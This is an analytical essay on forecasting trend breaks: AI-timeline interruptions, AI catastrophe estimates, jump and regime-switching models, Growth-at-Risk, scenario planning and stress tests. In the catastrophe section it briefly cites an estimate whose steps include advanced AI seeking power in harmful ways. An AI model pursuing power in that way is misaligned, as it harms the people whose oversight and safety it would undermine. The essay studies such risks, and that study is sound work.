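The final estimate depends less on how the five interruptions are correlated than on how the five technical steps are. Suppose the interruption figures are ordinary probabilities rather than conditional ones. The chance of avoiding all five would be 15 percent if the interruptions never overlapped, and 70 percent if the smaller ones happened only in worlds that also had the largest. Multiplying the figures gives 38 percent. The final estimate would therefore stay between 0.16 and 0.74 percent. Treating the technical steps the same way could raise their joint probability from 1 percent to as much as 16 percent, so the dispute is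 mostly about technology.

The list also contains only interruptions that slow AI down, though a race between governments or an investment boom could speed it up. If such a push had a 1 percent chance of bringing transformative AGI before 2043 in worlds that would otherwise miss the date, it would add about one percentage point, more than all five interruptions subtract.

The technical estimates look far too low after the progress of 2025 and 2026, although cheap robots remain a separate problem. Interruptions matter more to the forecast if AI is otherwise likely to succeed, but faster progress also leaves less time for them to happen. Spread evenly over 20 years, a 62 percent chance of derailment is about 5 percent a year, or 14 percent over three years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that anyone who expects transformative AGI within five or ten years should substantially reduce their estimates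 of derailment.

### Policy and politics

The risk of war is probably not spread evenly over time, because AI progress can change it. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles and without an invasion. If so, faster AI progress would raise the yearly risk of war.

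US export controls on chips slow Chinese AI companies by cutting off their access to the best chips made in Taiwan, but they may also raise the risk of war. China's need for those chips was thought to protect the island, an effect known as the silicon shield. Lawfare suggests that the controls may be weakening it, because China has less to lose from a war if it can't buy the chips anyway. A forecaster who counts export controls only as a reduction in China's computing power would miss this possible increase in the risk of war, and a war could slow American companies too.

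Regulation can also keep people from using AI for things it is able to do. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, regulation accounts for almost all the probability of a gap of more than ten years between powerful AI and its widespread use. But the essay also notes that regulators have delayed even Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years. A delay of that length could make an employment forecast five years early even if the capability curve behind it were exactly right.

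Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that political change needs a different kind of forecasting. People who trusted straight lines on logarithmic graphs predicted AI capabilities well. AI's course now depends more on questions such as whether the United States and China will negotiate, how the public will react to a serious accident, and whether tensions over Taiwan will disrupt chip supplies. Nardo writes that "none of these can be answered by extrapolating a log-linear graph".

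Kokotajlo's technical predictions have been more accurate than his political ones. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, he correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological worlds. There was less propaganda than he feared, and the split did not happen. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but it also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

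Two scenarios with the same lead author are a small sample, and a specific political prediction is easier to get wrong than a number with a wide range. The explanation is still plausible. Computing power and investment grow by many small steps, which average out, while one election or one leader's decision can change a policy overnight. Political events can be forecast, as crowds of forecasters showed when they predicted the invasion of Ukraine, but they were watching troops at the border and had no trend to extrapolate.

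### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Unlike war and regulation, an AI catastrophe has no precedent. Forecasters can count past wars and epidemics, however badly, but they have no earlier cases of AI killing a tenth of humanity.

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, also estimated the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from AI. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

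| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Participants gave these answers after five months of working in teams, writing out their reasons and competing to win prizes for persuading others. The experts still put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, and the risk by 2030 about 200 times as high.

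Part of the disagreement was about when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants forecast the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The gap shrank only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do. Faster progress since 2022 makes the later forecasts more relevant than the original ones, but it doesn't show which group was right about the danger.

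Nobody can score these forecasts for decades, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say. People who did this well tended to give lower risks. Among the experts, the best fifth had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for the experts overall, but that fifth was only five people. The method also rewards knowing other people's opinions. The superforecasters did better on it because they were better at predicting one another, and many had discussed forecasts together for years.

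Hadshar lists other estimates from the same period or earlier. Metaculus users gave a 1.9 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a 10 percent chance by about 2120 of any AI catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential, a broader category than extinction. Another estimate for the same date was 0.0005 percent. Joseph Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders later did. He gave four steps, from powerful AI being feasible to its seeking power in harmful ways, probabilities of 65, 80, 40 and 65 percent, which multiply to about 14 percent. Further steps lowered the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 to 5 percent, so this method can support worry about AI as easily as doubt about it.

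All these figures predate the AI systems of the past three years. The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### When the calculation may be wrong

The superforecasters' figure for extinction by 2030 is one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such small numbers need special care. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is sound. The full chance is

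P(disaster) = P(disaster, if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the estimated risk of disaster in a safety report is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, those two chances multiply to one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, though these were mostly in rounding or copying.

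One of their examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists calculated a risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing a mistake, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

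The physicists' safety argument for the collider was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety and overlooked the anthropic shadow. The collider had run for five years before Bostrom and Tegmark corrected this, and their calculation gave a risk below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument therefore need not mean that the danger is real, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats the chance of a flawed assessment as an upper limit on the risk, which is safer than treating it as an estimate.

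Independent arguments lower that ceiling. A 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge, so we would already have seen signs of them in nature, and that dangerous ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million.

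The same formula applies to a trend line. Under the fitted model of air travel, a shortfall like that of 2020 had a 1 in 30 billion chance of happening, so almost all the real risk came from the chance that the model was wrong. The formula also applies to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 0.4 percent chance of AGI by 2043. The judges of the contest they entered had put that chance at roughly 10 to 45 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the ten-step framework is flawed, and the judges' range is right in that case, the estimate rises to between 1.4 and 4.9 percent.

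The argument is much weaker for larger probabilities. If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, it is almost certainly too low, because the true probability cannot be much lower. The experts' 12 percent could be too high or too low, so the chance of error makes that figure less certain but does not raise it.

### Probabilities without a reference class

The more basic objection is that none of these numbers deserves to be called a probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer who gives a house a 1 percent chance of flooding can point to similar houses, but AI catastrophe has no obvious reference class, or group of comparable cases. A forecaster could compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, which have never wiped out humanity, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable one. The choice largely determines the estimate, and no data can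 show which comparison is right. A government may therefore learn more about the forecasters' assumptions than about the risk from AI when it reads estimates that range from 0.0005 to 10 percent.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection that AI risk lacks objective probabilities with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching, and they had no large statistical trials to support them either. Managers still had to decide, and leaving things as they were also carried risks. The paper argues that this lack is a matter of degree, and that people who manage risk routinely work with vague and disputed expert judgements. It also rejects the charge that this reasoning would justify blocking anything with a tiny risk of huge disaster, because the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

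The reply is right that decisions can't wait for a reference class, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have much less evidence than the *Challenger* engineers had. The engineers knew the shuttle's parts and could draw on earlier flights, while the forecasters are reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

How much the missing evidence matters depends on the decision. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent and experts put it at 3 percent, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks. Either estimate is precise enough for that purpose. Halting AI development for several years would mean giving up far more, so the difference between the estimates could reverse a government's decision about whether to do it.

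## Adding jumps, regime changes and hazards to a trend model

A forecaster who thinks a trend might break can build the chance of a break into the forecast instead of repairing the trend afterwards. The methods for doing this differ mainly in whether they assume that, after a break, the series continues from a new level, switches to a state it has been in before, starts again somewhere unknown, or stops growing. Each method also needs at least one number that past data barely determine.

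### A trend with random jumps

The standard formula for pricing stock options assumes that a share price can move only slightly in a short time. Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, added occasional large jumps, caused by important news about a company. The same model works for any trend in logarithms:

log y(t) = log y(0) + bt + s√t × Z + J₁ + … + Jₙ

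Here b is the trend, s is the size of the ordinary noise, Z is a draw from a standard bell curve, and each J is one jump. The number of jumps, n, is random. If jumps arrive at an average rate of λ a year, then

P(n jumps in t years) = e^(−λt) × (λt)^n / n!

The forecaster supplies b, s, λ and a distribution of jump sizes, and gets a probability distribution for y. This distribution averages the forecasts with no jumps, one jump, and so on, each weighted by the probability of that number of jumps. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary trend.

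Increasing the ordinary noise is not a substitute for adding jumps. Merton shows that people who sell options using the standard formula tend to earn slightly too much in quiet periods and then lose heavily when the price jumps, and that no finite variance in the formula would have protected them. If jumps occur λ times a year on average, with mean zero and standard deviation δ, they add λδ² to the yearly variance. Jumps with a δ of 0.9 once in 50 years and jumps with a δ of 0.18 every two years both add 0.0162, but people would need to prepare for them very differently.

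The data are too sparse to estimate λ precisely. Air travel has had one fall as large as that of 2020 in about 71 years of records, which gives a best estimate of 1.4 percent a year. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.04 to 8 percent, a 200-fold range. One event is also not enough to estimate how much such falls vary in size.

Adding jumps to a trend can also count crashes twice. A growth rate measured over a period that includes crashes already reflects them, so a forecaster who adds jumps needs to subtract their average effect from the trend, as Merton does to keep the expected return unchanged. If there is a 2 percent yearly chance of a permanent 60 percent fall, counting it twice understates average growth by 1.2 percentage points a year. The 2011–2019 trend in air travel contained no crash, so a forecaster should add jumps to it without this correction.

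### Switching between regimes

In 1989 the economist James Hamilton proposed a model in which the economy moves between two states, such as expansion and recession, each with its own average growth rate. Let p be the chance that an expansion continues into the next quarter, q the chance that a recession does, and π the probability that the economy is in recession now. The probability of a recession next quarter is

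π′ = πq + (1 − π)(1 − p)

The growth forecast is the average of the two states' growth rates, weighted by the probability of each state. When the next growth figure arrives, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of recession, based on how likely that figure was under each state.

In an invented example, let the probability that an expansion continues into the next quarter, p, be 0.95, and the same probability for a recession, q, be 0.75. Growth averages 1 percent a quarter in expansions and −0.5 percent in recessions, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If the economy is certainly expanding now, the chance of recession is 5 percent next quarter and 13 percent four quarters ahead, and it never passes 17 percent. Expansion is therefore the most likely state at every horizon, and professional forecasters also nearly always predict expansion a year ahead. One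 quarter of −0.5 percent growth raises the probability that the economy is already in recession to 28 percent, and a second raises it to 71 percent.

Ordinary growth rates are easy to estimate because every quarter provides evidence about them, but how precisely p can be estimated depends on the number of recessions in the record. With six recessions, the 95 percent interval for the rate at which they begin runs from about a third of the best estimate to slightly more than twice it. The model also covers only the kinds of regime its builders included. A two-state model fitted to data from before 2020 had no third state for that year's lockdowns, which were not a typical recession.

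### Change points with an unknown destination

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, drop the assumption that the series moves between familiar states. After a break, it starts again from parameters drawn at random from a broad range. Their method tracks the run length, r, which is the time since the last break. Nobody observes r directly, so the method keeps a probability for every possible value and updates them with each new data point:

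1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable the new value was, given only the data since that break.
2. Multiply the result by 1 − H for the case in which the run continues, and by H for the case in which a new one begins.
3. Rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Forecast the next value separately for each run length and average the forecasts, using the probabilities as weights.

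H is the hazard rate. It can depend on how long the current run has lasted:

H(τ) = P(run lasts exactly τ) / P(run lasts at least τ)

The simplest choice is a constant hazard, H, which makes the chance of a break at the next step H whatever the data have been doing. *Predictive change point detection for heterogeneous data* (2023) makes the same point about the waiting time until the next break, whose distribution a constant hazard fixes in advance. The model can therefore use the data to estimate when the last break happened, but not to predict when the next one will come.

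In an invented example, a series has long stayed near 0 with noise of standard deviation 1, and a break would move it to a new level drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 with standard deviation 10. Then a value of 4 arrives. If the hazard is 2 percent per period, the probability that a break has just occurred is 85 percent. If the hazard is 0.2 percent, the probability is only 35 percent. If the next value is also 4, the probability rises to at least 99.9 percent under either hazard. A bad guess about the hazard therefore matters little once some data have arrived after a break, but before then the forecast probability of a break depends entirely on that guess.

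Adams and MacKay chose the hazard by hand in their three examples. They assumed one break every 250 measurements for the rock around an oil well, every 250 trading days for American share prices in 1972–1975, and every 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, for British coal-mining disasters. The estimated breaks in the well data match the visible shifts, and the forecast's error bars widen just after each break, as they should when there is little data on the new level. These examples are only demonstrations, because Adams and MacKay did not compare the accuracy of their forecasts with that of simpler methods.

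*BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to images, recommends basing the hazard on knowledge of how breaks arise in the system, and using a constant hazard only when no such knowledge is available. For instance, a forecaster of chip supply could raise the hazard after 2028 if the danger of a war over Taiwan is likely to increase then.

### A yearly hazard of interruption

Many forecasts need something simpler, which is the chance that a trend gets through to a given date without interruption. If the hazard rate is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on, that chance is

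S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

If the first interruption delays progress by D months and later ones are too unlikely to matter, the average delay by year t is (1 − S(t)) × D, where S(t) is the probability of no interruption by then. For example, an invented hazard of 5 percent a year gives a 34 percent chance of an interruption over eight years. If the interruption causes a delay of 20 months, the shorter of the published estimates for a loss of Taiwan's chip industry, the average delay is about seven months. The actual delay would be either zero or 20 months, and the median is zero.

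The length of the interruption may be as uncertain as its probability. Using the longer estimate of 15 years would raise the average delay ninefold without changing h at all. (With so long a delay, much of it would fall after the eight years were over.)

### Three branches for an AI forecast

The probabilities in the next example are also invented. An AI measure doubles three times a year, close to the pace of METR's time horizon since 2023. Over two years, a forecaster considers three possibilities:

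- The trend continues, with probability 70 percent. Six doublings give 64-fold growth.
- A jump adds two extra doublings, with probability 15 percent. Growth is then 256-fold.
- Progress stops after the first year, with probability 15 percent. Growth is then 8-fold.

The median is still 64, the same as without the other branches. The mean is

0.70 × 64 + 0.15 × 256 + 0.15 × 8 = 84.4

The jump contributes 38.4 to this total and the stop only 1.2. Although the two are equally likely, the mean rises because a jump adds 192 to the trend's 64 and a stop removes only 56. The average number of doublings, however, is 5.85, slightly below the trend's six, and corresponds to 58-fold growth. A forecaster who reports an "expected" value should therefore say which scale the average uses.

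The next table varies the probabilities. The interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Trend | Jump | Stop | Median | Mean | 80 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 64 | 64 | 64 to 64 |
| 70% | 15% | 15% | 64 | 84 | 8 to 256 |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 64 | 90 | 64 to 256 |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 64 | 76 | 8 to 256 |
| 80% | 5% | 15% | 64 | 65 | 8 to 64 |
| 55% | 30% | 15% | 64 | 113 | 8 to 256 |
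| 30% | 15% | 55% | 8 | 62 | 8 to 256 |

(A real forecast would also include ordinary noise within each branch, so the figures would change less abruptly.)

The median changes only in the last row, where the stop is more likely than not. The interval changes when a branch's probability passes 10 percent. The mean changes with every change in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from the trend to the jump adds 1.9 to the mean, while moving it to the stop subtracts less than 0.6.

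The size of the jump matters even more. With four extra doublings instead of two, growth in that branch would be 1,024-fold and the mean would rise from 84 to 200. Historical rates of technological discontinuity are little help in choosing either number, because they are based on jumps worth a century of earlier progress, and two extra doublings are worth eight months at this pace.

The low branch may be the most useful part of the forecast for planning. A company that borrows to build data centres assuming 64-fold growth has a 15 percent chance of getting only an eighth of that growth.

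### Growth-at-Risk

Economists have tested Growth-at-Risk models more thoroughly than most methods for forecasting bad outcomes. These models usually estimate the growth rate that an economy has only a 5 percent chance of falling below, given current conditions. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016) uses current GDP growth and an index of American financial conditions, which combines 105 measures such as borrowing costs and debt levels.

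The method uses quantile regression, which fits a separate line for each percentile of future growth:

percentile τ = β₀ + β₁ × current growth + β₂ × financial stress

For the 5th percentile, a data point below the line counts 19 times as heavily as one the same distance above it, so the best line has about 5 percent of the data below it. The three economists fitted lines for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles. For each quarter, they then fitted the four values with a smooth curve that can lean to one side and have heavy tails.

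Financial stress lowered the bottom percentiles of growth much more than the top ones. When credit is tight, a very bad year becomes more likely, while the best plausible year stays about the same. A forecast of average growth doesn't show most of this.

They tested the method by forecasting American growth from 1993 to 2015, using only data from earlier quarters for each forecast. Outcomes fell below the low percentiles about as often as predicted, though the middle of the distribution was less accurate. The forecasts were also close to those fitted to the whole record, which includes the 2008 crisis. Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a summary by the same economists, concludes that the procedure would have given well-calibrated forecasts in real time.

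That goes somewhat further than the test supports, because the test used revised data that nobody had at the time. Amburgey and McCracken (2022), in *On the Real-Time Predictive Content of Financial Conditions Indices for Growth*, reconstructed earlier versions of the financial index to remove this advantage. The small sample is also a concern, because the first forecast drew on 80 quarters, of which only about four could lie below the 5 percent line.

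### What the critics found

Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020), in *When Is Growth at Risk?*, are much more pessimistic. Because financial stress and weak growth tend to appear together, they tested how much financial data add to other economic indicators, and found that they add very little in 13 advanced economies. They could estimate average growth reasonably well, but not how the spread, skew and tails of the distribution change over time.

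All the models tested gave a low probability to the recession that began in the first quarter of 2008. Their one-quarter-ahead forecasts widened to include worse outcomes only after financial stress had soared in the fourth quarter. In early 2020, models with financial data indicated a downturn sooner than the others, but no model came close to predicting its size.

A simpler competitor also does well. Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared quantile regression with GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility, in 24 countries. In its basic form,

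next variance = w + a × (latest error)² + c × (latest variance)

where w, a and c are constants. The forecast interval widens after a large surprise and then gradually narrows, without any financial index. GARCH did about as well as quantile regression and perhaps slightly better.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Calibration means that events with a 5 percent forecast happen about 5 percent of the time, and a model can be calibrated while forecasting nearly the same risk every year. The critics asked whether the forecast risk rises before a recession, which is a harder test. Calibration may be enough for a business deciding how much cash to keep in reserve. A central bank that wants to act before a crisis needs the forecast risk to rise beforehand, and the evidence that Growth-at-Risk does this is weak.

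Newer versions may do better. Eguren-Martin, Kösem and colleagues (2026) built separate financial indices for different percentiles of American growth and report considerably better out-of-sample forecasts than competing models. Measures of credit and risk were more informative about bad outcomes, while measures of debt moved more with the median. *Calibrated quantile prediction for Growth-at-Risk* (2024) adjusts the percentiles with conformal prediction, which uses the errors of earlier forecasts, and also finds improvements, especially in the tails.

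### A heavy tail on an ordinary centre

Quantile regression has trouble with the most extreme percentiles because so few data points lie beyond them. One solution is to use an ordinary model for the centre of the distribution and a power law for each tail, much as the peaks-over-threshold method does for epidemics. If M is median growth and u is a low threshold, then for any growth rate y below u,

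P(growth < y) = P(growth < u) × ((M − y) / (M − u))^(−α)

Adrian, Sasaki and Wang (2025), in *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk*, let α vary with current growth and financial stress. They show that the original method implicitly keeps α constant, so worse conditions can shift and stretch the distribution but cannot make its tail heavier.

The data determine α poorly. Suppose that median growth is 2 percent and that growth falls below −1.7 percent one year in ten.

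| Tail exponent α | Growth in the worst 5% of years is below | Growth in the worst 1% of years is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.7% | −6.0% |
| 1.5 | −3.9% | −15.2% |

Halving α lowers the 5 percent figure by about one point and the 1 percent figure by about nine points. A quarterly record of 124 years has about 50 quarters in its worst tenth, but because year-long growth periods overlap, those quarters may represent only a dozen independent events. An α estimate of 3 from a dozen events has a 95 percent interval from about 1.3 to 4.7, so both rows of the table are plausible.

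The new method nevertheless did well in a long test. For each of 488 quarters from 1895 to 2016, the researchers forecast a range that should contain American growth over the following year 90 percent of the time, so about 49 outcomes should have fallen outside the ranges. With the original method 27 did, and with the new one 48 did. Because the forecasts overlap, this is weaker evidence than 488 separate tests would be, and the misses could still have come in long runs even though their total was about right.

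The original method's ranges were too wide, the opposite of the usual complaint about trends. This was particularly true after 1945, when growth became much steadier but the ranges stayed about as wide as before. A model that allows for disasters can give them too much or too little weight.

### When the probability is a guess

The main objection to all these methods is that the probability of a break comes from a handful of events or from somebody's judgement, and the result is no more reliable than that estimate. The three-branch example gives a jump a 15 percent probability, but nothing in the calculation supports that figure over 5 percent, which would lower the mean to 65-fold, or 30 percent, which would raise it to 113-fold. A reader who sees only an expected growth of 84.4-fold may mistake it for a measurement.

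More sophisticated statistics can't supply the missing evidence, but they can help a forecaster choose a number without it. *Robust Forecasting* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2020) studies forecasts when the data can't distinguish between several possible distributions, for example because a structural break may be about to happen. It suggests choosing the forecast whose worst case is least bad, which depends on how the forecaster defines "bad". For example, the yearly chance of another collapse in air travel could be anywhere from 0.04 to 8 percent. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who wants the smallest worst-case expected penalty should say 8 percent. One who wants to minimize the largest possible gap between their expected penalty and the one they would have received for forecasting the true probability should say 4 percent, the midpoint. Both are well above the best estimate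 of 1.4 percent, so a forecaster who chooses to take this precaution should disclose it.

Leaving the jump out of the model doesn't avoid guessing its probability, which answers the main objection to including it. In Merton's model, an ordinary trend assumes that λ is exactly zero. The 2020 drop in air travel rules out that value for air travel. METR's time horizon has no clearly established jump in about seven years of data, which is consistent with a yearly jump probability anywhere from zero to about 35 percent. The 15 percent chance of a jump over two years, or about 8 percent a year, is well within that range.

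This reply shows convincingly that a probability of zero needs a defence like any other, but it doesn't show that 15 percent is right. A poorly chosen jump can make a forecast worse than the plain trend. The forecaster can at least publish the branches and their probabilities alongside the mean. A reader who thinks a stop is twice as likely can then replace 84 with 76, and one who thinks a jump is only a third as likely can replace it with 65.

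## Scenarios and stress tests

In scenario planning, stress testing and robust decision making, analysts start by assuming that a break has happened and tracing what it would do to a particular plan. A company that borrows to build data centres, for example, can work out whether it would survive a halt in AI progress before anyone agrees on how likely a halt is. The answer sometimes makes the probability less important.

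### Shell before the 1973 oil crisis

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's planners, describes their work in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). From 1965 Shell had planned six years ahead with a system that, in Wack's words, suited a world of "more of the same". Longer-range studies then suggested that oil demand could not keep growing as it had. The planners went through these steps:

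1. In 1971 they wrote four scenarios by varying obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries charged. Top managers found nothing in them to act on.
2. They separated what was already settled from what was still open. For each producing country, they compared its oil reserves with the income it could usefully spend. They concluded that no country had plenty of both, so the countries with the most oil had good reason to hold some back.
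3. In September 1972 they presented two families of scenarios. In one, a disruption of supply came in 1975, when an important price agreement was up for renegotiation. In the other, the world somehow avoided a disruption.
4. They spelled out what avoiding it would take. One scenario needed three "miracles": enough new oil in every region at once, producers willing to sell all of it, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.
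5. They asked Shell's larger companies to test their existing strategies against the disruption.
6. In 1973 they made the disruption their main scenario. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

The fourth step is the most useful for anyone who extends trends. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil region a 30 percent chance of yielding the reserves that the old growth path required. If there were only three regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, and this was only the first miracle required. Continued growth depended on many things going right, even though it had looked like the cautious assumption.

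Arab producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled. Shell (2024) says that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst". Most of the evidence for this comes from people who took part, and even their accounts are mixed. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Jefferson (2022) reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that the highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. A year later, the official price of Gulf oil was above $11. Jefferson became Shell's chief economist only after the embargo began, and he warns that his memories differ from other people's.

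Historians also disagree about whether scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that scenarios gained their standing through the business of selling management ideas, and has questioned whether they affected Shell's operations. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, used Wack's papers and British government archives and concluded that scenarios influenced both the company and the government. Turnbull also notes that other oil companies warned governments of shortages, so Shell's method was not the only way to foresee them.

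Acting on scenarios could also be expensive. Jefferson reports that the early scenarios led Shell to buy half of a nuclear reactor business in 1973. Shell sold its share in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably.

### A bank stress test

Bank regulators use a more numerical method. They assume a hypothetical recession, calculate each bank's losses, and check whether it would still have enough capital, which is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first.

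In the stress test that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, American unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent, and share prices fall by 58 percent. The Federal Reserve enters this scenario and each bank's data into models that project the bank's losses and income. It then compares the bank's lowest projected capital ratio (capital divided by risk-weighted assets) with a floor of 4.5 percent.

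Figures for one lender, Ally, in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Bank-Specific Results* show the arithmetic:

| | Before the recession | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | $152.8 billion | $151.6 billion |
| Capital ratio | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Capital | $15.6 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Capital required by the floor | $6.9 billion | $6.8 billion |

The recession in the stress test costs Ally about $3.8 billion of capital, leaving it $5 billion above the required minimum. All 32 banks tested stay above the minimum, despite combined losses of $708 billion.

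Whoever designs a stress test must decide how severe to make the recession, even without having to estimate its probability. A mild scenario can hide a danger just as well as a low probability can.

In an earlier American test, a federal regulator passed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the country's housing finance, in all 24 quarters it tested them between 2002 and 2008. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury. Frame, Gerardi and Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found two main faults in the test. The regulator had estimated its model from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lending practices changed a great deal. Its severe scenario also had house prices rising for ten quarters and then falling by 11 percent, whereas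 they actually fell by 18 percent.

The test itself extrapolated past trends. It assumed that borrowers would keep behaving as they had before 1997, and it copied its house prices from a regional slump that began in 1984. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model every quarter and added information such as credit scores, it showed a shortage of capital a year earlier than the real test could have. With the actual fall in house prices as the scenario, the updated model showed a shortage by the end of 2006.

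They don't conclude that every test should assume the worst, because a scenario harsh enough to guarantee that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac never failed might have cost more than the stability was worth. They also suggest that the regulator left its model alone because the law made it publish every detail, so any change meant a lot of administrative work. The Federal Reserve now faces a version of this problem. It left its own models largely unchanged in 2026 while it consults the public on them.

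### Searching for the conditions of failure

A stress test follows one path, or a few. In robust decision making, a method from the American research institute RAND, analysts run a plan through thousands of possible futures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes how they use statistics to find clusters of similar futures that expose the plan's weaknesses, then change the plan and test it again. They repeat this until the people responsible settle on a plan that does acceptably well across most of the futures.

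The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used this method to plan for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures up to 2060. One of their goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet.

The search showed that the existing plan was vulnerable when the long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought that averaged less than 13 million. Because planners can watch for both conditions, the analysts replaced fixed investment schedules with rules. Each year in the simulations, managers checked the reservoirs and the previous five years of flow. Whenever the readings fell below a threshold, they added the next measure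 on a list, such as conservation or desalination.

In such a search, analysts choose the simulated futures rather than sampling them according to their real-world probability, so a plan's failure in 30 percent of them does not mean it has a 30 percent chance of failing. The search can also find only breaks that the model can represent. A model of river flow can simulate a dangerous drought, but it can't simulate a lawsuit that overturns the water-sharing agreement unless somebody adds one.

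### Why a detailed story feels likely

Imagining a break in detail makes it feel more likely, even though adding details can never raise a scenario's probability. The chance that two things both happen is never higher than the chance of either one alone.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations that year, and their average was 0.47 percent. The second group therefore rated a break accompanied by an invasion as more than three times as likely as the first group rated a break for any reason. The invasion supplies a cause,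 and people seem to judge a scenario by how coherent it is instead of how often such events happen.

Dividing an event into cases, known as unpacking, has a similar effect. In an experiment published by Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, some students estimated the share of American deaths from natural or unnatural causes. Others estimated the shares for specific causes, such as cancer or accidents, and for the remaining causes.

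| Cause of death | Estimate for the whole category | Sum of estimates for its parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
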